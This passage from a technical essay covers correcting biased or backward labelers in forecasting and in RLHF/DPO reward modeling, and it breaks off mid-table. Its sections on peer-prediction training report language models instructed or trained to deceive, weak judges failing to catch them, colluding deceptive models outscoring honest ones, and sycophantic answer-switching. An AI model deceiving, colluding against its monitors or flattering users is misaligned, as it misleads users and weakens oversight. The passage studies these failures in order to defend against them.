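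It adapts slowly, though. After 100 questions, the copy of a labeler who was right 40% of the time has about 60 times her weight. If she then starts being right 60% of the time, she needs another 100 questions to match the copy's weight, and the developer follows the worse of the two for most of that period. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it compares the developer with the entrant who did best over the whole stream.

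Inverting probabilities also requires some care, because the result can be overconfident. Carla's inverted copy assigns 30% to events that happen 40% of the time. This is on the correct side of 50% but too extreme, so the copy scores no better than always assigning 50%. A developer could add a second, less extreme copy that assigns 40%.

### Why reversal often fails in practice

Reversing a labeler's choice between two answers gives the other answer, but when there are more than two, it only rules one out, which is much less useful. Suppose a labeler predicts which quintile of the rankings an asset will finish in, as in M6, and is right only 10% of the time. Ruling out her choice and guessing among the other four succeeds 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% for a random guess among all five. Reversing a written critique may not mean anything, since the opposite of "this trade ignores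 interest-rate risk" isn't a better critique.

Losses can also come from trading costs, which anyone who reverses the trades also pays. Suppose each trade wins or loses $1 and costs 5 cents. A trader who is right 48% of the time loses 9 cents per trade on average. Someone who reverses all her trades gains 4 cents per trade from her bad judgment but pays 5 cents in costs, for a net loss of 1 cent. At that cost, reversal makes money only if she is right less than 47.5% of the time.

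If the error becomes widely known, other traders will bet against it too. When a bad stock-picker recommends a share, these traders sell it, and the price falls until the recommendation is no longer a mistake. Reversing the labeler's answers then stops being useful, even though she hasn't changed.

Labelers may also change their answers if they learn that a developer reverses them. One who owns a share could say "sell" so that the developer's model recommends it. A helpful labeler could do as much damage by reversing her own answers, since the developer would then restore her original mistakes. Paying labelers for the accuracy of their answers before any reversal discourages both. But the payments also show a labeler that she is often wrong, and if she improves, reversal will spoil her better answers. If a labeler can learn from her mistakes, telling her about them is simpler than reversing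 her answers.

### The fund that bet against Jim Cramer

Jim Cramer hosts the stock-picking show *Mad Money*, and some investors think it is best to do the opposite of what he advises. On 1 March 2023, Tuttle Capital Management launched one fund to buy the stocks he recommended and another to bet against them. Northern Lights Fund Trust IV's *Semi-Annual Report* (2023) shows that by 31 August the fund that followed Cramer had gained 6.20% and the inverse fund had lost 5.04%, while the Nasdaq-100 index had gained 30.39%.

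Neither fund attracted many investors. Fortune (2023) reported that the one following Cramer had drawn $1.3 million and would stop trading on 11 September. On 25 January 2024, Tuttle announced that the inverse fund would close too, with 13 February as its last trading day. By then it had lost 15% since its launch, according to InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024). ETF.com's *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered* (2024) reported that the S&P 500 gained 25% over the same period.

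The inverse fund's loss doesn't show that Cramer picks stocks well. At the end of August 2023, its bets on falling prices were worth about 90% of its assets and its bets on rising prices only about 21%, so it was mostly betting against a rising market. A better way to reverse a stock-picker is to bet against the picks and put the same amount into an index. Up to August, the picks trailed the Nasdaq-100 by roughly 24 percentage points, so this approach would have gained about that much before costs. But six months and a couple of dozen stocks are far too little evidence to judge his picks, especially when a few technology companies were driving the index.

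The fund's results also depended on its manager's judgment. Cramer makes many recommendations and changes his mind quickly, so Tuttle's team had to decide which ones to bet against and when to stop. The fund traded so much that it replaced its portfolio almost 27 times in six months.

A longer record suggests that Cramer is mediocre. Hartley and Olson (2016), in *Jim Cramer's 'Mad Money' Charitable Trust*, found that the portfolio he co-managed gained 3.38% a year from August 2001 to March 2016, against 5.59% for the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested. They attribute much of the gap to the portfolio not being fully invested in the market. The shortfall was no longer statistically significant in several versions of their analysis that adjusted for the kinds of stocks he held. An investor who simply bet against the portfolio for those 15 years would have lost money, because it went up.

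The evidence is better for a short-lived error among Jim Cramer's viewers. *Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2012) found that stocks jumped overnight after he recommended them on television, then fell back over the next few months. Betting against a stock just after the jump might have made money, but the pattern was strongest in small, thinly traded stocks, which are the hardest to bet against.

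### Correcting a crowd that believes in people's goals

When a judge is biased but still informative, a developer should correct the bias without reversing the judge's answers. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides an example. It covers 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, with questions such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?"

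The final prices implied that 49.4% of the answers would be yes, but only 45.0% were. Among markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 percentage points. In markets about outside events, the average gap was only 0.9 points. The bias also appeared in markets where the askers never traded, so their own optimism alone doesn't explain it.

This error meets most of the conditions for a correction. It persisted over time, with personal markets differing from others by 3.1 points among those created in 2021–2023 and by 4.2 points among those created in 2024–2026. A developer can also recognise the affected questions from their wording. But the correction shouldn't cover every question about someone's future, because the 294 markets that named an unwanted outcome, such as falling ill, showed little sign of the bias.

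A price of 50% on a personal market corresponded to about a 39% chance of success, so a developer could lower that price to 39%. Reversing the prices would be a serious mistake, because high-priced goals succeeded more often than low-priced ones.

Even the right correction helps only a little. Chen and colleagues fitted one to markets that had resolved before 2025 and applied it to later ones. The Brier score improved by 1.5%, with a margin of error that included no improvement. The gain was small because miscalibration, measured with Murphy's formula, accounted for only 0.004 of the personal markets' overall score of 0.105. Removing all of it would have improved the score by about 4%. Most of the remaining error came from not knowing who would succeed. The people who asked the questions often did know, and their trades supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer. A developer would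 probably gain more by asking them for progress reports than by refining the correction.

### Choosing what to do with a labeler's answers

Whether to discard or reverse a labeler's answers depends on how often events happened at each probability the labeler gave. A developer should make this choice using earlier questions and check it on later ones.

| What the labeler's record shows | What to do with new answers |
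|---|---|
| Events happen about equally often whatever she says | Discard her answers and use the baseline |
| Events happen more often when she says they are likelier, but her probabilities are too extreme | Shrink them towards the base rate |
| Her probabilities are informative, but consistently too high or too low on a recognisable kind of question | Correct them on that kind of question only |
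| Events happen less often when she says they are likelier | Discard her answers, unless reversal passes the tests below |

Reversed answers should beat the best available baseline on the later questions, after any costs, not just a coin toss. Reversing a labeler who is right 40% of the time gives 60% accuracy, which is no use by itself if a market price is right 74% of the time. The developer should also have a plausible explanation for the labeler's error, such as trend-chasing, and should keep scoring the labeler's answers so they can stop reversing them when the error stops.

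Testing a labeler to find out whether to reverse her answers is rarely worth the money. A test long enough to show that she is right only 45% of the time costs thousands of dollars, and reversing her answers makes them right only 55% of the time. Unless the developer already has a record of her accuracy, the money is usually better spent looking for someone who is right 55% of the time without reversal.

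## Eliciting judgment when outcomes come late or never

To find a labeler who is right 55% of the time, we need outcomes to score her answers against. A forecast of a company's profits in 2040 can't be scored for years, and nobody will ever know how a company that merged would have done without the merger. Economists and statisticians have developed several ways to judge answers in such cases by comparing them with other people's answers. These methods can reveal a lot about a group, but not whether most of its members are right.

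### What agreement can and can't reveal

The usual starting point is a model Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from several recorded answers. It treats the truth as unknown and gives each labeler her own error rates. Software guesses the true answers, estimates the error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of the field and states its key assumption, that labelers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

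A case with three labelers shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions, and each labeler's accuracy, p, is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. Let c = 2p − 1, so that c is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two labelers agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2.

Suppose the first and second labelers agree on 62% of questions, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. The products of each pair's c values are therefore 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.36, so c₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6.

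| Labeler | Accuracy if c₁ is 0.6 | Accuracy if c₁ is −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 70% | 30% |
| Third | 60% | 40% |

Both columns fit the data perfectly, and collecting more answers doesn't help, just as with the Bradley-Terry formula when labelers' reliability can be negative.

Software still has to pick a column, and it usually picks the one in which the majority is right. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes a majority vote as the natural and common way to start the calculation. That is sensible for labeling photographs of dogs, but for picking stocks it assumes that the majority is right, which is what the developer wants to find out.

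The GLAD model, which Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009, explicitly allows for backward labelers. It gives each labeler an ability α and each question an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A labeler with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability is wrong more often than right. GLAD can therefore identify one backward labeler in a sound group, but the same ambiguity prevents it from identifying a backward group.

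### Settling the direction with a few known outcomes

A developer may need very few outcomes to learn whether the whole group is right more or less often than chance, which is the only fact missing. Suppose agreement rates show that 25 independent labelers are each right either 60% or 40% of the time. Their majority is then right either 85% or 15% of the time. If the developer checks the majority against just three known outcomes, trusting it if it is right on at least two and reversing it otherwise, that choice will be correct about 94% of the time. Reaching the same confidence by testing one labeler alone would take nearly 60 outcomes.

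Known outcomes can show whether to trust or reverse expert judgment only if they come from the same kind of question. Stock analysts' long-term forecasts tended to be high before the market did badly, but their short-term forecasts did not, so a developer who checked only short-term outcomes would have missed the pattern. Old long-range questions whose answers are now known are a better check, as long as the developer hides names and dates.

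A group can also be right about ordinary companies but wrong about fashionable ones. Each kind then needs its own check, because mixing them can make the model's estimates worse than a majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which some workers are experts on one type of item and know nothing about another. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each worker's ability is fixed, and in this example its error falls much more slowly than majority voting's as the data grow.

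### Paying people for predicting one another

Dawid and Skene's model takes the answers as given. Peer prediction is meant to improve them by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original version in 2005.

Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and each labeler independently forms the right view 70% of the time. A labeler who thinks it will rise should expect a colleague to say "up" 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The developer uses the Brier score, where lower is better, to score her "up" as a 58% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say "up", and her "down" as a 42% forecast of the same thing. If she believes the share will rise, she expects a score of 0.244 for saying "up" and 0.269 for saying "down".

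The developer has to know the 70% in advance to do this calculation. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) write in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that later methods removed this requirement.

When most people share an error, peer prediction penalises anyone who recognises it. Suppose a labeler realises that a popular share is overpriced, but expects 80% of her colleagues to say "up". She expects a score of 0.21 for saying "up" and 0.30 for saying "down". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that peer prediction scores measure how an answer correlates with other answers, not its quality. They also cite experiments in which groups settled into dishonest patterns of reporting more often than into the honest one.

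### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way for an informed minority to overrule a mistaken majority. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess at how everyone else will answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The researchers' main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people think it is Philadelphia. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) reports that when the researchers asked MIT students, 33% answered no, while the students predicted on average that 23% would. "No" was ten points more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

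The method works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common. Prelec and colleagues explain this by imagining two worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, only 60% do. People know these two figures but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction. Counting votes can't show which world is real, because a majority says yes in both.

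Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and less well on general knowledge, with 14% fewer.

The art questions are the most relevant to experts who do worse than chance. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had only a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, and a majority of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time. They knew that expensive works are rare, so they guessed low. But they voted "expensive" more often for works that were, so the method could correct them without using any prices, by lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

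The surprisingly popular method has helped less with forecasts. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports a study in which 100 online workers a week predicted the 2017–18 American football season. The method got 174 of 256 games right, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people (a tie counted as half). That difference could easily be luck. Both figures come only from the 12 to 33 people a week who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, a group the researchers chose after looking at the data. The method did much worse when all the participants were included.

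The method also can't correct a mistake that no labeler recognizes. If no labeler has any evidence that a popular share is about to fall, their votes and predictions will be the same whether or not it is, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. The method may even reject a correct majority. Suppose 80% of labelers say "buy" and predict that 90% will agree, while 20% say "sell" and predict that 60% will say "buy". The average prediction for "buy" is 84%, which is higher than the actual 80%, so "sell" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it, although the sellers may only have overestimated how many people think like them.

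### Paying for surprising answers

Prelec had already used the same idea in 2004 to pay people, in a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person's score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share giving her answer / predicted share) + accuracy of her own prediction

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. The accuracy part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, describe a version of the Philadelphia question in which 80% of people say yes and predict 95% agreement, while 20% say no and predict that 80% will say yes. The scores work out as follows:

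| Answer | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80% of people) | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| No (20% of people) | +1.11 | 0 | +1.11 |

Weighted by group size, the scores add up to zero, so the people who are right gain what the people who are wrong lose. In a large group whose members share the same background beliefs, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. Unlike in Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, the developer doesn't have to know what those beliefs are.

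If everyone shares an error, however, everyone gives the same wrong answer, correctly predicts that the others will too, and scores zero. People who share an error with most of the group still expect to score best by reporting it honestly. The scheme rewards a dissenter only when her answer is more common than the group predicted.

### Using other labelers in place of the outcome

Surrogate scoring rules are designed to estimate the score a labeler would have received from the real outcome. Liu and Chen use the answer of another labeler, chosen at random, in place of the outcome, then correct for how often such answers are wrong. Natarajan and colleagues apply the same correction to a training loss.

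Suppose colleagues are wrong 30% of the time whether or not an event happens, and a labeler gives an event an 80% chance. Her true Brier score would be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The developer instead gives her −0.41 if the colleague says it happened and 1.09 if the colleague says it didn't. If it happened, her average score is 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.04, which equals her true score.

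The developer can estimate the 30% from agreement, by counting how often one labeler says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. Liu and Chen proved that larger groups add no further information. They also proved that the counts leave two possibilities:

| | Most labelers right | Most labelers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose true answer is yes | 70% | 30% |
| How often each labeler is wrong | 30% | 70% |
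| One labeler says yes | 58% | 58% |
| Two both say yes | 37% | 37% |
| Three all say yes | 25% | 25% |

Liu and Chen conclude that the developer needs at least one more piece of information, and show that knowing whether yes or no is true more often is enough. This is easy for company earnings, because most companies beat their forecasts. But it doesn't help with the comparisons used in RLHF if the developer shuffles the order of each pair, because the first output is then better half the time in both columns. Liu and Chen suggest making the shares unequal by adding questions with known answers, which again requires outcomes.

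*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical trial in which forecasters estimated whether scientific findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the work. Many of the questions had no outcome to score against, so the organisers used surrogate scores to weight the forecasts. They cautioned that without outcomes they could say little about whether they had found the best experts.

The correction fails when labelers share a source of error. If every labeler repeats a newsletter that is wrong 60% of the time, they always agree, so the formulas put their error rate at zero. The developer would then score everyone on how closely they follow the newsletter.

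### Asking forecasters to predict a panel

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed a simpler method in 2021, reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group and organisers pay them for coming close. If the groups can't communicate, the truth is a natural target for both, so each forecaster has a reason to research the question. The method works for questions about the distant future and about policies nobody adopts.

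The developer has to trust the panel's judgment. If a labeler thinks an event has a 30% chance but expects the panel's median to be 60%, her best answer is 60%, so even labelers who know better have reason to repeat a widely shared error.

Reciprocal scoring lets the developer bring in outside information by choosing a panel of people with good records on similar questions that have already been resolved. The developer should also collect each forecaster's own probability and make clear that this answer doesn't affect her pay.

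### Asking several AI models

AI models can easily answer the same question many times. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether agreement among such answers is a useful check, using five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each model answered every question 25 times. They tried majority voting, two kinds of confidence weighting, weighting by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular method. None consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, all the methods performed at chance.

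The models made many of the same mistakes. Even when they had to choose A, B, C or D in response to random characters, some pairs of models made choices with correlations of up to 0.35.

On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The reversed rule did no better than chance on the other question sets, so this result doesn't justify reversing the method in general. The exam's creators had also rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so the models' errors on the exam partly reflect this selection.

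*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a more favourable result on reasoning problems. It took 12 candidate solutions from one model and used agreement among different models to choose between them. On one benchmark, this gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for choosing the model's most common answer. The paper attributes the improvement to different models making less similar errors.

The two results are probably compatible. A hard maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that agree on one answer have often found the right one. But a question about whether a share will rise has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong will agree. Letting the models exchange views doesn't reliably solve this. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models confidently agreed on false claims after doing so, however the researchers connected them.

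### Training a model on peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate scoring model estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, first without and then with another model's answer (the source) in front of it. The source receives:

ln P(target's answer given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

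If seeing the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source gains ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, the source loses 0.69. Every model takes each role in turn, and its score is its total as a source. The scoring model never has to determine which answer is correct.

In the main experiment, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The researchers first damaged a model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question, which recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. This worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

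Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak scoring model can't work out the answer alone and relies heavily on the source, so a misleading source does visible damage.

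Peer prediction isn't always better than an ordinary judge. In one test, its scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 when the scoring model had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. The scores of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.24. Depending on the pair of models, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. A developer should therefore test the chosen combination of models on questions with known answers before relying on it.

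### Whether a shared mistake acts like collusion

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest and they and the scoring model all start from the same background beliefs. If those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately best when the pools of participants and scoring models are large and diverse enough. Neither proof covers participants who collude. In tests with four models, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive and a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring. With a smaller scoring model, the honest models scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

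A common human error would affect the scores in much the same way as planned agreement, because the formula uses only the answers and not the reasons behind them. Suppose three traders say "buy" because a share has been rising, and a fourth correctly says "sell". The scoring model starts by giving any trader a 60% chance of saying "buy". That chance rises to 70% if another trader says "buy" and falls to 45% if another says "sell". Each of the three then scores about 0.01 on average, while the trader who is right scores −0.29.

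A shared error is worse than collusion in one respect. Colluders have to coordinate, so a developer may be able to stop them by keeping them apart or paying one of them to defect. These measures don't work on people who sincerely make the same mistake, because they don't need to coordinate. Rewarding honesty only encourages them to keep reporting the mistake, and recruiting more people from the same profession would enlarge the pool without making it more diverse.

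Written answers offer some hope because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. A trader who writes that most people will buy because the share is up 30%, and then explains why they are mistaken, may help the scoring model predict other people's answers in a way that a bare "sell" can't. However, Qiu and colleagues tested models that were told or trained to deceive, not experts who were sincerely wrong.

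Their results by subject give some reason for concern. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). Common misconceptions could explain the negative correlation in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' background beliefs differ more outside science.

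### Truth serum against sycophancy

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 replies to each question. Every reply contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The researchers scored the 64 replies against each other and trained the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones, without using the correct answers.

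After training, the model changed its answer on 4% of test questions when the user's opinion was added, down from 23%. Its accuracy with the opinion added rose from 80% to 93%. The evidence is limited because the test had only 100 questions, the researchers ran each experiment once, and three of the five models they tried barely improved on this test.

They also don't fully know why it works. Rewarding only the predictions, regardless of which answer the model gave, reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score. Rewarding only the surprising answers made the model give the same answer to everything.

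The direction problem appears here too. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that a model reversing every answer would earn the same reward for its answers as an honest one. They rely on the model starting out mostly honest, since any gradual move towards reversal would first lower its reward.

This method suits sycophancy unusually well because the model often has the right answer but changes it under pressure. Trend-chasing analysts, by contrast, believe what they say. Mytsyk and colleagues warn that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

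Even for sycophancy, training on known answers was more efficient. Using the correct answers to the same 800 questions, with made-up user opinions attached, cut the rate of changed answers to 1% and took about an eightieth of the computing power.

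## Building a reward model from labelers of unequal quality

A developer with outcomes for a few hundred questions usually has opinions on thousands more, and would like to train one reward model on both. To let labelers count differently, the developer can use the version of the Bradley-Terry formula that has a reliability number, β_k, for each labeler k:

P(labeler k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

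Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The ordinary formula is the case where every β is 1. During training, labels from someone with a β near zero barely move the scores, and labels from someone with a negative β move them against that person's stated preferences.

For pairs whose scores differ by 1, a labeler who is right with probability p has a β of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is also her weight in a vote. A developer who has tested the labelers can therefore start each β at the labeler's shrunken voting weight instead of an arbitrary value.

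Much recent work doesn't allow for annotators who are worse than random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that annotators either judge carefully or answer at random, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment on a scale from 0 (random) to 1. Neither model covers an annotator who works carefully but is usually wrong. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole and Agarwal (2026) estimate workers' reliability and the scores together, and report that their method is robust to both adversarial and careless workers.

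### Using outcomes to fix the direction

The labels alone still can't show which direction is right. Suppose each pair contains a share that has risen sharply (the riser) and one that hasn't. Dana and Eli pick the riser 73% of the time, and Farah picks it 27% of the time. Two reward models fit their answers perfectly:

| | Risers are better | Risers are worse |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap in the riser's favour | +1 | −1 |
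| β for Dana and Eli | 1 | −1 |
| β for Farah | −1 | 1 |
| Predicted chance that Dana or Eli picks the riser | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted chance that Farah picks the riser | 27% | 27% |

The developer can break the tie by entering outcomes as the answers of one more labeler, whose β has to be positive. Suppose the riser did worse in 13 of 20 past pairs. If β for outcomes is 1, the better share wins 73% of the time, so each outcome favours one model over the other by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Six more outcomes went against risers than for them, so the full set is about 400 times (2.7⁶) as likely under "risers are worse" as under the other model.

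Real markets are much noisier. If the better share wins only 55% of the time, β for outcomes is 0.2, and the same 20 pairs favour "risers are worse" by a factor of only about 3. Reaching a factor of 400 would take roughly 300 independent pairs.

The developer also has to check both models, because training adjusts the scores in small steps and can settle on the model nearer its starting point even if the other one fits the outcomes better. It is safer to fit the reward model twice, starting once near each model, and keep the version that predicts the outcomes better.

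### When backward labelers outnumber good ones

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fitted this formula without outcomes to the answers of simulated experts. Good experts tended to prefer the better option, backward experts tended to prefer the worse one, and noisy experts guessed. The table shows how often the fitted scores matched the true ranking (a correlation above 0.5) in 200 runs:

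| Experts | All scores start at zero | Scores start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 good, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 good, 1 backward | 100% | 36% |
| 1 good, 3 backward | 0% | 62.5% |

When all scores start at zero, every expert has the same influence on the first step, so the larger camp sets the direction. Experts who agree with that direction then gain influence, and the method begins to reverse the answers of those who disagree. With large random starting scores, the direction depends mostly on chance.

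The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when good experts outnumbered backward ones, and noisy experts made little difference. So the method would probably learn the right direction from three good labelers, two backward ones and five who guess, but with two good labelers and three backward ones it would probably learn the reverse of the truth.

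When good experts were in the majority, reversing the other experts' answers worked well. On a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one backward expert among four, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. Training that weighted all four experts equally almost never succeeded. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three noisy experts with a backward one roughly doubled the final score, from 263 to 533, because a backward expert's answers, unlike a noisy expert's, contain information.

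These backward experts preferred the opposite of what was right on every question, which makes them easier to correct than real people. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an expert who was backward only some of the time, the method mostly ignored that expert's answers instead of reversing them. They did not use outside information to determine which direction was correct, leaving that to future work. They also warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's answers could override a valid preference.

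### Labelers who are experts on only some questions

A single β can't describe an analyst who judges ordinary companies well and fashionable ones badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much such differences matter by simulating four teachers, each an expert on a different part of a task. On a walking task, the average final score was 259 when a random teacher judged each comparison and 890 when the teacher who knew most about it did. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but this is weaker evidence because they varied widely across only five runs.

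Some comparisons paired clips from different teachers' specialities, so no teacher could judge them well. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoided this and raised the walking score to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips provides little information. Similarly, a developer in finance could ask a bond specialist to compare two bonds rather than a bond and a biotech share.

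The algorithm was given each teacher's expertise on every question, which a developer wouldn't have. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and co-authors that learns expertise from the comparisons, but it doesn't allow expertise to be negative, and it uses a trusted set of answers to choose the final version of the model. A developer who suspects that labelers tend to prefer the worse answer on one kind of question needs a separate β for that kind, and enough outcomes of that kind to determine its sign.

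### Estimating reliability while training a language model

Recent methods for language models estimate how often each labeler is right and adjust the training to match. In Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *RE-PO*, η is the chance that a given labeler's answer is correct, and p is the probability that the model being trained gives to her choice being better. The method's confidence in her label is:

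w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives a labeler's choice only a 20% chance of being better. If her η is 0.9, w is 0.69, so training still favours her choice. If her η is 0.6, w is 0.27, and training favours the other answer. Her new η is the average of w over all her labels, and the cycle repeats.

Both this method and the one that Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* improved on ordinary direct preference optimisation. Both teams used MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 people, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model decides which of two answers is better. The table gives the trained models' win rates, adjusted for the length of their answers:

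| Study | Model | Ordinary training | With labeler reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

These gains show that another model rated the answers higher, not that the answers were right. On Arena-Hard, a test of harder requests, the Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

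Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for MultiPref's labelers, who could choose either answer or a tie. Random guessing would average 0.33. The researchers had no outcomes to check the labels against, so they measured reliability against answers inferred from the labelers themselves, as in Dawid and Skene's model, and a group that shared a mistake would score well. The few labelers below 0.4 had mostly given too few labels for a good estimate, so their low scores are weak evidence that they were bad judges.

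Their method also gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers agree. With the scaling set to 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable labelers all choose the same answer, and 0.51 if they split three to two. This is sensible when errors are independent, but a mistake that all five make would count about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split.

Cao and colleagues' method partly guards against shared mistakes, because it uses the model's own probability that a label is right, p, to help decide which labels to trust. They started with models that already gave good answers, set every labeler's initial reliability to at least 0.5, and warned that the method might fail with a badly misaligned model. A model trained on thousands of articles recommending rising shares may well favour the trend-chasers' choice. If p for that choice is 0.8 and the trend-chasers'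 η is 0.9, w is 0.97.

### Methods that treat wrong labels as exceptions

Other methods look for individual labels that don't fit, without asking who gave them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an allowance, δ, to the score gap for each label:

P(label) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A large δ can account for a label that contradicts the scores, but the method adds a penalty of λ × |δ|, so large values should be rare. The method beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks, including when the simulated labelers paid too much attention to the end of each clip. Its theoretical guarantee requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero as the data grow.

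That condition fails long before most labels are wrong, and when most are wrong, the method makes the result worse. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the worse of two outputs. With many labels, the ordinary formula gives the worse output a lead of 0.41. If λ is 0.1, the robust method gives it a lead of 2.64, which the ordinary formula would give only if 93% of labelers preferred it. The lead grows because the allowances cancel most of the influence of the 40% who were right.

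*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead corrects direct preference optimisation for a single flip rate, the share of labels that are reversed. The method assumes that the developer knows this rate, though in practice it is chosen by testing several values on held-out data. Like Natarajan and colleagues' correction, the method can't distinguish a flip rate of 40% from one of 60% if the held-out labels come from the same labelers. Restricting the rate to below one half removes the ambiguity by assuming that most labels are right.

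Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight, from 1 (trust it) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). They randomly flipped some of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons and trained a small language model on the resulting data. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

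| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Corrected for the known flip rate | A weight for each comparison |
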